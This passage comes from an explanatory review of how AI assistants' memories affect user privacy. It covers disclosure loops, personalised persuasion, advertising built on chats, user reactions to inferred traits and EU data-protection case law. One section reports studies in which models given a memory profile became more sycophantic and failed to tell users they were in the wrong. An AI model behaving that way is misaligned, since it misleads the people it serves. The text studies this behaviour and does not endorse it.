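The wording of a memory also affected the results. With the privacy prompt, the recipient's first guess about GPT-6.1 Sol's user was right in 14 per cent of cases when the memory held bare statements such as "The person has type 1 diabetes", and in 21 per cent when it held detailed records. The researchers suggest that details give the assistant more to include in a reply. A blunt entry may be safer when the assistant writes to other people, although it is worse if someone else opens the memory page.

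An assistant can avoid these leaks and still act on the user's needs. For example, it can ask whether a hotel room has a refrigerator without saying that the user needs it for medication. If even that would reveal too much, the researchers propose that the assistant explain the risk and let the user decide whether to send the message.

### Whether memory draws out more disclosure

Stored details can also affect what users say next. In one simulated example, a user mentions changing shifts, and the assistant records this. In a later conversation, the assistant assumes the user works shifts. The user agrees and adds a new detail, which the assistant also records.

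*Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, also from October 2026, simulated 300 users to measure how much this loop adds to what an assistant's records reveal. Each user had 24 attributes, such as age, income, citizenship and disability, taken from one real respondent to an American census survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played each user in 80 conversations, and four other models played the assistant.

In both versions of the experiment, the assistant's model wrote a summary after every conversation, but the assistant could read its earlier summaries in only one version. A language model then used each user's full set of summaries to guess the 24 attributes. Any difference between the versions therefore had to come from how memory changed the conversations. The table shows the average share of attributes guessed correctly after 80 conversations, with less weight given to closely related attributes such as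 personal and household income.

| Model reading the summaries | Assistant used memory | Assistant did not use memory |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own model | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.8% | 57.3% |

Memory added six to eight percentage points, so most of what the summaries revealed did not depend on the assistant using them. Six of the attributes have only two possible values, so some of the correct answers required little information. The effect of memory also took time to appear, because conversations with memory were shorter and at first sometimes revealed less. With one model, this lasted until about halfway through the experiment.

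The timing of the disclosures supports the researchers' explanation. Users gave away an attribute in about 21 per cent of their opening messages, whether or not the assistant used memory. In later messages, after the assistant had replied, the figure was 18.5 per cent with memory and 12.1 per cent without. With memory, the assistant brought up a personal detail from an earlier conversation in more than a third of its replies.

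To test whether disclosures build on each other, the researchers continued some of the runs from the fortieth conversation and had another model remove every mention of a randomly chosen group of attributes from the assistant's replies. Over the next ten conversations, users stated 37 of every 1,000 of these attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 other attributes. The reduction was 2.3 times what the researchers had predicted from the effect of a mention on the user's next message. Each mention therefore seems to make further mentions and disclosures more likely.

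Refusing to answer did not protect the simulated users. In a version where they tried not to state their attributes, uninsured users declined to discuss health insurance more often than insured users did. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess that the user was uninsured. Its guesses were then more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones.

The study's only evidence from real people is the eight-person pilot described earlier. Each participant had 30 conversations about their own lives, and the researchers switched memory on or off after every five. The researchers told participants not to state any of eight attributes, such as age, income and occupation. Across the group, the model's first correct guess came after a conversation with memory on for 31 attributes, and after one with memory off for only 7. All eight people showed the same pattern, but the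 group is too small to establish how large the effect is.

The most effective remedy was a short instruction to the assistant not to state, assume or ask about a personal attribute unless the user raised it. With the Qwen model as the assistant, this cut the share of correct guesses from 56 to 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without memory. Across the two models tested with the instruction, answers stayed as helpful as before. The protection was weaker when Kimi K3, a more capable reader, read the Qwen summaries. The share then fell only from 62 to 58 per cent, compared with 53 per cent without memory.

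### Agreement with the user

An assistant that remembers its users may also become more inclined to tell them what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model, sending an average of 90 queries each.

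The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a memory profile the researchers had extracted from those conversations. GPT-4o classed an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest the person asking had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority view of three human judges 81.5 per cent of the time.

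| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

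With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault in about 75 per cent of its answers, up from about 30 per cent. Knowing the user may not have caused this increase. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the past conversations did not, so the instruction may account for much of the difference. Unrelated conversations with no information about the student also made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable by 15 points and Gemini by 9. In the two models the researchers checked, agreement did not increase with how accurately the model could describe the student's personality.

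Giving the models another student's profile with the same instruction would show whether the personal content matters. The researchers had to build the profiles themselves because companies don't make their memory features available for this kind of test. All five models are now old. The result for GPT-5.1 shows that a memory profile doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

Knowledge of the user did matter in a second test, on politics. The students read short explanations of a possible government policy on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. A model had written two versions of each, one with the student's conversations and one without. The students rated how closely each version reflected their own views, from 1 to 4, and judged how well the model had described their politics.

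On average, the conversations made no significant difference. But when a student considered the model's description very accurate, the explanation was closer to their views than when the model inferred nothing, by about 0.4 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 with GPT-4.1 Mini. Some students may have stated their politics while chatting, so the test doesn't distinguish what the model inferred from what it was told. Jain and colleagues did not measure whether the slanted explanations changed anyone's opinions.

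### Choosing on the user's behalf

Some assistants now choose films or restaurants for people as well as advising them. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested how a stored profile affects such choices. They showed GPT-4o pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed, so neither was a bad choice, and asked it to pick one for that user. They repeated this 50 times for each of 1,000 people and compared GPT-4o's picks with random picks from the same pairs.

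GPT-4o's picks covered a modestly narrower range of topics than the random ones. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations when GPT-4o received a profile, which included a 20-line description based on the person's status updates, and 0.21 when it did not. The profile did have a benefit, because GPT-4o favoured popular pages more without one.

In a second experiment, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from a catalogue, and GPT-4o wrote the profiles from their ChatGPT histories. The agent with a profile again made less varied choices than the agent without one, though its choices were less mainstream than the participants' own. An assistant can therefore be right about someone's tastes and still narrow the range of choices by picking the most likely option every time. The participants did not have to live with the agent's choices, so the experiments can't show whether people's tastes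 would narrow over time.

### Rewriting questions before they reach the assistant

Users could give the assistant less to remember instead of relying on it to be discreet. Dash and colleagues built a tool for this, called Attribution Shield, alongside their audit of ChatGPT's memories. It predicts what ChatGPT might store from a question, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

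The researchers adapted three open language models to the task, either by fine-tuning them on data from five of the audit's participants or by putting examples in the prompt. They report that over 94 per cent of the rewritten questions "prevent attribution", but their test was narrower. They showed GPT-4o about 36 pairs, each containing an original question and its rewrite, and asked which better preserved privacy. GPT-4o chose the fine-tuned model's rewrite 94.4 per cent of the time, which would be 34 out of 36. It always chose the rewrite from the model with examples in its prompt.

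The test did not check what ChatGPT would store from the rewritten questions. ChatGPT can turn an impersonal request into a fact about the user, as it did with the request for bands like Nirvana. It might also store "User wants to quit cannabis" after the impersonal question about cannabis. To find out, the researchers could send the original and rewritten questions from new accounts and compare the resulting memories.

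Rewriting can also remove information that the assistant needs. One person in the data asked about diabetes and gave her age, weight, symptoms and a blood-sugar result. Without those details, she would get general information instead of an answer about her own case. Two of the researchers judged that 87 per cent of the fine-tuned model's rewritten questions, and 91 per cent of the other model's, preserved the usefulness of the answer.

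*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* found a similar trade-off over many conversations. When another anonymising method rewrote everything the simulated users typed, the summaries revealed less, but the assistant lost nearly all of the improvement in its ability to follow on from earlier conversations.

### Persuasion matched to the person

The best-known evidence that knowing people's traits can help persuade them comes from advertising on Facebook. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by Likes that were associated with a trait in the myPersonality data.

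In the first campaign, for a beauty retailer, the researchers wrote one set of advertisements for extraverts and another for introverts. One advertisement for extraverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and one for introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". The researchers showed both sets to women whose Likes suggested they were extraverted and to women whose Likes suggested they were introverted. Women were 1.54 times as likely to buy something when the advertisement matched their Likes.

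However, the campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to only 390 purchases. If matched and mismatched advertisements had reached equal numbers of women, the rates would be about 15 purchases per 100,000 women for matched advertisements and 10 for mismatched ones. Five extra sales per 100,000 could be worthwhile for a retailer, but almost everyone ignored the advertisement whether or not it was matched. Matched advertisements also drew more clicks and installations in the other two campaigns, for a crossword app and a puzzle game.

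In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that the researchers had not randomly assigned people to advertisements. Facebook's software decides who within a target audience sees each advertisement, and it favours people it predicts will respond. The women who saw a matched advertisement may therefore have already been more likely to buy than those who saw a mismatched one.

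Matz, Kosinski and their co-authors replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain the results. The pattern of purchases gives them some support. If Facebook had shown one advertisement to keener shoppers, that advertisement should have sold better in both audiences. To produce the same pattern as matching, the software would have had to favour the extraverted advertisement in one audience and the introverted one in the other. This is possible, because the software can learn who responds in each audience separately. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people within each audience to an advertisement would settle the question.

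Language models make it easy to write a different message for each person, and some experiments suggest that this makes messages more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people in all. Messages that ChatGPT had tailored to a trait such as extraversion influenced people more than untailored ones.

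In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, including age, gender, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81 per cent higher odds of moving the participant towards its side than a human opponent without it. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time.

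In that comparison, GPT-4 differed from the human debater both in being a machine and in having more information. Without personal information, its advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that the information helped, but a significant result in one condition and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the conditions differ. The estimate with personal information is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval for the increase in odds of 26 to 161 per cent.

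Much larger experiments found little benefit from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader's personal details did not make them significantly more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation increased the average change in opinion by less than one percentage point. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and the choice of prompt increased it by up to 27 per cent.

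The large experiments are better evidence for political arguments, because they compare the same kind of message with and without personalisation. They don't rule out a larger effect on purchases, where a person's tastes matter more than the strength of an argument. None of these experiments gave a model months of the person's own conversations. A stored entry such as "User wants to leave her husband" might help a persuader more than knowing her age and political party, but this hasn't been shown.

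### Advertising from chats and connected apps

Companies already use conversations to choose advertisements. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes how a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, after which the system runs an auction among advertisers.

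Reports from August 2026 differ on whether ChatGPT also uses older conversations to choose advertisements. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that advertisements on the Free and Go plans depend on the current conversation, not on past chats or memories. *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* (Teixeira, 2026) reports that when advertisements reached Brazil that month, ChatGPT used people's history to personalise them. The rules may depend on the country or the user's settings, so memories may still affect which advertisements some people see.

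Teixeira adds that OpenAI says it does not share personal data with advertisers. This addresses one of users' main worries, but OpenAI can use a private conversation to choose an advertisement without showing the conversation to anyone. An advertiser that knows what kind of conversation prompted the advertisement can still learn something about a user who clicks on it.

OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026. A user who clicks on an advertisement can talk to an agent sponsored by a business. These conversations are closer to the debates in the persuasion experiments than ordinary advertisements are, because the agent can respond to each objection as the user raises it.

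Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to target advertisements since 16 December 2025, according to *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025), a post by Proton, a company that sells privacy products. Meta had announced the change that October in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*. In its example, someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking might later see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to target advertisements. But the research on Likes shows that ordinary interests can also carry information about these attributes, so advertisements based on other topics may still reveal something about them.

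Meta's newer assistant, Muse, collects information more widely. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports, based on internal instructions, that Muse maps its users and their contacts, including people who don't use it, and shares anonymised insights across its system. Using those profiles to choose advertisements would be a further step.

In October 2026, Google changed its privacy policy so that information from services people connect through Personal Intelligence can help personalise advertisements, according to Sood (2026) in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*. Google doesn't use the content of Gmail, Drive or Photos for this by default, but it can if users connect them to an eligible service. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, reports that the affected advertisements include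 those in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Users can disconnect the apps, but Sood notes that information Google has already saved may stay in their search history.

The Gemini app may be the next to carry advertisements based on users' conversations. In early December 2026, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind was advertising a job that involved building them. The listing describes using context from several messages to match people with relevant advertisements, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026). Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the advertising work.

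## How users judge inferences about themselves

People can object to what a company does with their conversations only if they know what its assistant keeps. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that a substantial group of participants mistakenly thought an assistant forgot everything when a conversation closed, and some opened a new chat to make it start afresh. Others thought memory was an extension of the model's training data, or said they didn't understand it.

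Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them, and they wanted its memory to be easier to see and control. These users were reacting to what ChatGPT had kept, while Monteiro and colleagues, whose software separates what users said from what a model infers, asked how people feel about the inferences.

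### Eighteen people and 215 inferences

Monteiro and colleagues recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, who uploaded their chat histories. The software took up to 100 recent conversations per person and up to four of the user's messages from each. GPT-4.1 mini extracted factual observations, and GPT-5.1 used them to propose inferences. On average, 208 messages produced 554 observations and 411 inferences, or about two inferences per message. In one of the paper's examples, the observation that someone is a software engineer at Google leads to the inference that they probably earn $180,000 to $250,000.

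GPT-5.1 also gave each inference a sensitivity score. The researchers instructed it to consider the type of information, the social setting, whether the user would expect the inference, and how much harm could follow if someone else learned of it. The inference about feeling pressure to work while ill scored 84 per cent. The researchers used the scores to decide which inferences to show people, and did not treat them as a measure of how private something really was.

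Each participant picked one inference that stood out in each of six categories, such as relationships and goals. The software then added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. One person had only one inference about relationships, so the total was 215 instead of 216. Because of this selection, the ratings can't be used to estimate how many of the 7,395 inferences were accurate or upsetting.

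Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 on accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness, surprise, comfort and whether it captured something meaningful. Comfort averaged 4.0. In a mood questionnaire afterwards, "interested" averaged 4.3, while "upset" and "afraid" averaged about 1.7.

Participants were curious partly because they learned something. One compared the tool to a journal and said it revealed patterns that were hard to see in the chats themselves. The setting probably helped too, since the researchers saw an inference only if the participant chose to share it, and no company was using the inferences to sell anything. People who would find the exercise alarming were also unlikely to volunteer for it.

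Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences averaged 1.7 for comfort, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She accepted the inference but had not expected a system to draw it from her earlier conversations.

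### Wrong descriptions and unwanted ones

Participants rated 166 of the inferences accurate and about 34 inaccurate, and were neutral about the rest. They were uncomfortable with 22 of the inaccurate inferences (about two-thirds) but only 15 of the accurate ones (9 per cent).

Monteiro and colleagues call the first group misrepresentation. In one case, the software treated a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant. In another, it treated a single request as a habit. They call the second group exposure. It included details of a researcher's unpublished work and an inference from legal records that touched on gender identity.

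The large gap suggests that people mind being misdescribed more than being found out. But the gap could partly arise because people rate true inferences they dislike as inaccurate, so those inferences are counted as misrepresentation instead of exposure.

Some accurate inferences seemed pointless to participants, who rated 23 of the 166 as not worth the system knowing. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked people and language models which stored attributes should affect the answer to a new request. Their hired annotators each chose about 20 per cent of the attributes, while the models chose 40 to 60 per cent. Even when models personalised answers using only the annotators' chosen attributes, the annotators rated 55 per cent of those answers no better than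 a generic one.

### Comfort with providers and advertisers

Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study also rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference. The table gives the average ratings, again from 1 to 5, along with the categories that drew the least and most permissive responses.

| Use of the inference | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
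| The AI provider improves future conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers show relevant advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other tools personalise actions for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

The nine participants most concerned about privacy still gave an average rating of 3.56 for their comfort with the provider using inferences. People explained that they had chosen to deal with the provider and got something in return, whereas they had no such arrangement with advertisers. The ratings fit this explanation. The more useful people thought an inference was, the more comfortable they were with the provider using it, but usefulness made no difference to their comfort with advertisers. Some feared that advertisers would exploit a health problem or another weakness.

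Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings don't distinguish dislike of advertisers from dislike of advertising. The survey also didn't cover ChatGPT's arrangement, in which OpenAI chooses the advertisements itself.

### A chatbot's account of its users' values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) gave people more time to examine what a model inferred about them. Twenty participants, with an average age of 23, chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved like a friend. They each sent it about 159 messages and filled in a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature.

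In a blind test, participants read four AI-written answers to each of five questions, including what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Three of the questions were ones they used themselves to get to know potential friends. They rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much).

| Basis for the AI's answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
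|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The answers based on chats also imitated participants' writing style, which may have raised their ratings. But the answers based on questionnaire scores were rated nearly as highly without using anyone's messages, so participants must have been responding partly to the views expressed.

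The researchers then had a model fill in the values questionnaire as each participant would, using only the chats. It matched the participant's answer exactly 30 per cent of the time and came within one point 64 per cent of the time. Choosing at random on the six-point scale would match exactly 17 per cent of the time and come within one point at most half the time. Weighted kappa is a stricter measure, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It averaged about 0.25 across the 19 values and ranged from 0.01 to 0.48.

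In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred a chart of their own questionnaire scores to the model's chart. By the end, though, 13 agreed that AI can understand human values. The model's explanations may have helped to persuade them. One man had rated the importance of his country being secure and stable at 5 out of 6, while the model had rated it at 2 only because he had never brought it up. After reading the explanation, he said the model was right and that he just didn't think about the subject. Other participants realized from the explanations that they had misread the questionnaire, so a change of mind could also be a correction.

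### The Forer effect

A profile can feel accurate even when it was written for nobody in particular. The American psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this by giving his introductory psychology class a personality test and, a week later, giving every student the same description, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. One statement said that the reader was at times "extroverted, affable, and sociable" and at other times introverted and reserved. Dickson and Kelly's *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* reports that the students rated the description's accuracy at an average of 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Nobody gave it less than 2, and only five gave it less than 4. The University of Western Ontario's *The Barnum Effect* gives an average of 4.2 for later replications.

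Forer (1949) argued in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* that such statements are useless because they apply to everyone. Knowing that an animal has two eyes, for example, doesn't help to tell it from other vertebrates, because all vertebrates have two eyes. The description did fit the students, but they mistakenly treated the fit as evidence that the test had measured something about them.

The inference that a user may feel pressure to work while ill has the same weakness, because it fits many employees and the word "may" makes it almost impossible to reject. The inference about the engineer's salary is a much better test, since it would be wrong for most people and the engineer can check it. Participants rated 77 per cent of the inferences accurate. If they would also have accepted 60 per cent of inferences about strangers, most of that apparent success came from statements that fit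 almost anyone.

The random answers in the study by Yun and colleagues provide a comparison of this kind. Participants rated them above 3 ("a little like me") on average, and some said they gave middling scores because the answers were pleasant or general. The answers based on chats scored more than a point higher, so the participants were recognising more than generic statements.

People may also believe a description because of its supposed source. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition* (2024), 238 people answered questionnaires and played an investment game that appeared to analyse their choices. They then read invented predictions about their future investing, credited to AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half the participants received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a longer related work, reports that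 people considered fictitious AI predictions more valid, personal, reliable and useful when they were favourable. Participants could not yet check these predictions, so the effect may be smaller for a description of someone's present habits.

Familiarity with online deception does not seem to have made people more sceptical. A 2025 study by Gonthier and Thomassin, described in The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, found that people still believe generic feedback much as they did in the 1940s.

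### When people reject a true description

People tend to accept flattering statements about themselves and reject unflattering ones, according to DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes*. A user may therefore keep the entry "is resilient" and delete "is anxious" when both are equally well supported, so rejection is not a reliable sign that an entry is false.

One woman in the study of values had told Day, "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist". The model gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid shame, but she had given herself 3, explaining that she didn't care much what others thought of her. Yun and colleagues conclude that the model confused private embarrassment with concern for public image. She may also have cared more than she liked to admit. Another participant thought his chats had revealed a wish to be rich that he had played down in the questionnaire.

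Asking the person again can't settle such cases. Ratings by friends or observations of behaviour could help, and 360info suggests that researchers add evaluations by trained human judges. These judges can be wrong too, but they have less reason to protect the person's self-image.

### What small groups of volunteers can show

The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of objection people have, but much weaker evidence of how common each one is. Of the 18 participants, 14 had felt uncomfortable. If they were a random sample of similar users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 91 per cent. The 215 ratings don't narrow that range much, because they came from only 18 people.

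Larger samples recruited the same way would have the same bias. Monteiro and colleagues needed people with long ChatGPT histories who were willing to upload them, and their participants were young and familiar with AI. Yun and colleagues recruited through personal and professional networks. People who avoid chatbots or share an account with a controlling partner might react very differently.

The circumstances also differed between studies. Most of the users interviewed by Chen, Molina and colleagues were unpleasantly surprised by what a product had kept, whereas the participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues had uploaded their histories to a tool they knew would draw conclusions. Those participants' curiosity doesn't guarantee that people would be curious about records they didn't expect a product to keep.

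### Letting users correct the record

Users usually know why they typed something, even if they can't always judge their own traits. One participant rejected an inferred interest in acting because it came from brainstorming for a course on acting for business. Others recognised material that they had pasted in or that another person had typed on a shared account. A user who objects "I only asked you one time" is disputing the evidence for a trait, and can be right about that whether or not they have the trait.

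An outside reader can also check the evidence, but not the user's reasons. Zhang and colleagues' annotators found problems with an additional 22 per cent of attributes when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. They could see that one translation request is weak evidence that someone is learning French, but only the user can say whether the inference is true. Having both outside readers and users check inferences would catch more errors than relying on either alone.

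This is a reason to show the source messages beside each entry. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants used those messages to decide whether to correct an inference or restrict its use. ChatGPT lets users mark some of the sources behind an answer as relevant or not, according to OpenAI, but users can't correct an inference they don't see.

A user who corrects her profile makes it more accurate, but not reliable. Suppose an assistant has stored 100 statements about her, 70 of them true. If she keeps 90 per cent of the true statements and half of the false ones, because many of the false ones are vague or flattering, the profile will contain 63 true statements and 15 false ones. The share that is true rises from 70 to 81 per cent, but she has also deleted seven true statements.

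A participant who spent ten seconds on each inference would have needed more than an hour to review an average set of 411, which came from at most 100 conversations. Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting users accept or reject new inferences before the assistant relies on them, but acknowledge that frequent requests for approval would be a burden. If assistants made fewer inferences, especially about traits, users would have less to review.

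They also propose separate controls for different complaints. A user could correct a false inference, keep a true one from reaching other companies, or let one expire when a task ends. With a single delete button, a company can't tell which of these the user meant. Someone may delete "User is looking for a new job" because it is false, because she has found one, or because she shares a computer with her manager. A company that counted every deletion as an error would misjudge its accuracy, though it should honour the deletion in all three cases.

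## How privacy law treats recorded and inferred traits

In EU law, an entry about a user counts as personal data whether the user stated the fact or the assistant guessed it. How the assistant got the information matters more when the user wants to correct the entry or the company needs consent to keep it. No EU court or regulator appears to have ruled on an assistant's memory, so lawyers have to reason from cases about residence permits, an accountancy exam, the partners of Lithuanian officials and orders from an online pharmacy.

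Three entries show how the rules might apply. "User wants to improve his energy levels" and "User has a fear of failure" are based on ChatGPT memories from the audit by Dash and colleagues, and "User takes an antidepressant" is invented.

### What the GDPR requires

All three entries are personal data under Article 4 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), because the assistant attaches them to a user's account. The same article defines processing to include recording, storing, retrieving, using and combining data. An assistant that infers that Ruth is anxious while answering a question is therefore processing her data, even if it never writes the inference down.

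A company needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 to process ordinary personal data. One of these is the company's legitimate interests, unless the person's interests or rights outweigh them. Article 9 is stricter and prohibits processing special-category data, such as data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For a general-purpose assistant, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent.

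Article 15 gives people the right to find out whether a company holds data about them and to get a copy. If the company did not collect the data from them, it must also tell them what it knows about the source. Under Article 16, people can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own.

### Assessments of a person

In *YS and Others* (2014), three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see an internal document called a minute, in which an official records an applicant's details and analyses whether the applicant qualifies. One of the three, known as S, had received a permit on the ground of "dramatic circumstances", in a decision that gave no reasons.

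The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that details such as an applicant's name, religion and language were personal data, but the authority's legal analysis was not. The analysis was information about how the authority applied the law, rather than about the applicant. The court added that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have mistakes corrected, and an applicant can't check a legal analysis in that way.

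If that reasoning applied to every conclusion about a person, a company could call "User has a fear of failure" its own analysis and refuse to disclose it. The court rejected most of that argument in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant, had failed the same open-book exam four times. He asked the institute that set the exam for all the data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner told him that exam scripts were not generally personal data.

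The CJEU disagreed, holding that personal data can include opinions and assessments as long as their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The examiner's comments on Nowak's script qualified on all three grounds because they assessed his performance, served to record that assessment and could affect his chances of entering the profession. The fear-of-failure entry qualifies in much the same way, because it describes the user and the assistant keeps it to shape later answers.

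The two judgments are not easy to reconcile. In *YS*, one reason the court gave for not calling a legal analysis personal data was that the applicants could not correct it. In *Nowak*, the Irish government and the commissioner objected that classifying exam scripts as personal data would give candidates rights of access and correction, but the court replied that these consequences could not affect the classification. The cases are easier to reconcile if the important difference is what the writer was assessing. The Dutch official was deciding how the law applied to a situation, while the examiner was judging what a person knew.

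A company might still rely on *YS* to withhold a model's reasoning about how to reply, such as a note that a cautious answer would be best. But the court in that case also said that a legal analysis can contain personal data, and that the applicant has a right to those data. If the reasoning included a statement that the user is anxious, the user could ask for that part.

### Correcting an opinion and seeing the whole record

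*Nowak* is less helpful to a user who thinks an assessment is wrong. The CJEU held that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose of collecting them. An exam script exists to show what the candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is an accurate record and the candidate can't correct it. The script would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed it up with someone else's, as would an examiner's comment that failed to record what the examiner thought.

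This means that users may have a weaker right to change a memory entry when it is worded more honestly. "User has a fear of failure" reads as a fact, so a user who has no such fear can argue that it is inaccurate. If the assistant had instead written "The model judged on 3 March that the user may fear failure", the company could answer that the model did judge this, so the record is correct. Ruth could still ask the company to add her own statement that she had flu. She could also ask it to delete the entry once it no longer serves its purpose, as the court said exam candidates might.

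The right of access may give users more data than the memory page does. In *YS*, decided under an older directive, the court accepted a full summary of the data if the applicant could use it to check the data. Article 15 of the GDPR now requires a copy, which the court interpreted in *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023) as a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. OpenAI's memory summary, which the company says is incomplete, would not meet that standard by itself. A European user could formally request the rest, although companies can limit disclosure to protect other people's rights.

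People mentioned in an assistant's memory of a user also have rights. In *Nowak*, the court noted that an examiner's comments on an exam answer can be personal data about both the candidate and the examiner. An entry saying that a user's husband drinks too much is therefore data about him as well as her. To use his right of access, he would have to suspect that the entry existed, and giving him a copy could expose what his wife had said in private.

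### Sensitive facts that someone has to deduce

Article 9 clearly covers an entry such as "User is gay". It is less clear whether it also covers information from which someone could infer that the user is gay. The CJEU considered this kind of inference in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a case involving Lithuania's Chief Ethics Commission. Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests, and the commission published much of the content of these declarations online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers might infer the sexual orientation of the person making the declaration.

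The court held that publishing data that could indirectly disclose sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, counted as processing special-category data. Part of the difficulty was that Article 9 refers to data "revealing" politics or religion but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Concerning" could suggest a more direct link, which would leave a partner's name outside the article. The court rejected this narrower reading because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because it would have defeated the purpose of the extra protection.

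The court applied the same approach to health in *ND v DR* (2024), usually known as *Lindenapotheke* after the pharmacy. Its owner sold pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon, including some that need no prescription. A rival pharmacist sued, arguing that customers had to be able to consent before the pharmacy processed their health data. Customers had entered only ordinary order details, such as their name, delivery address and the product they wanted.

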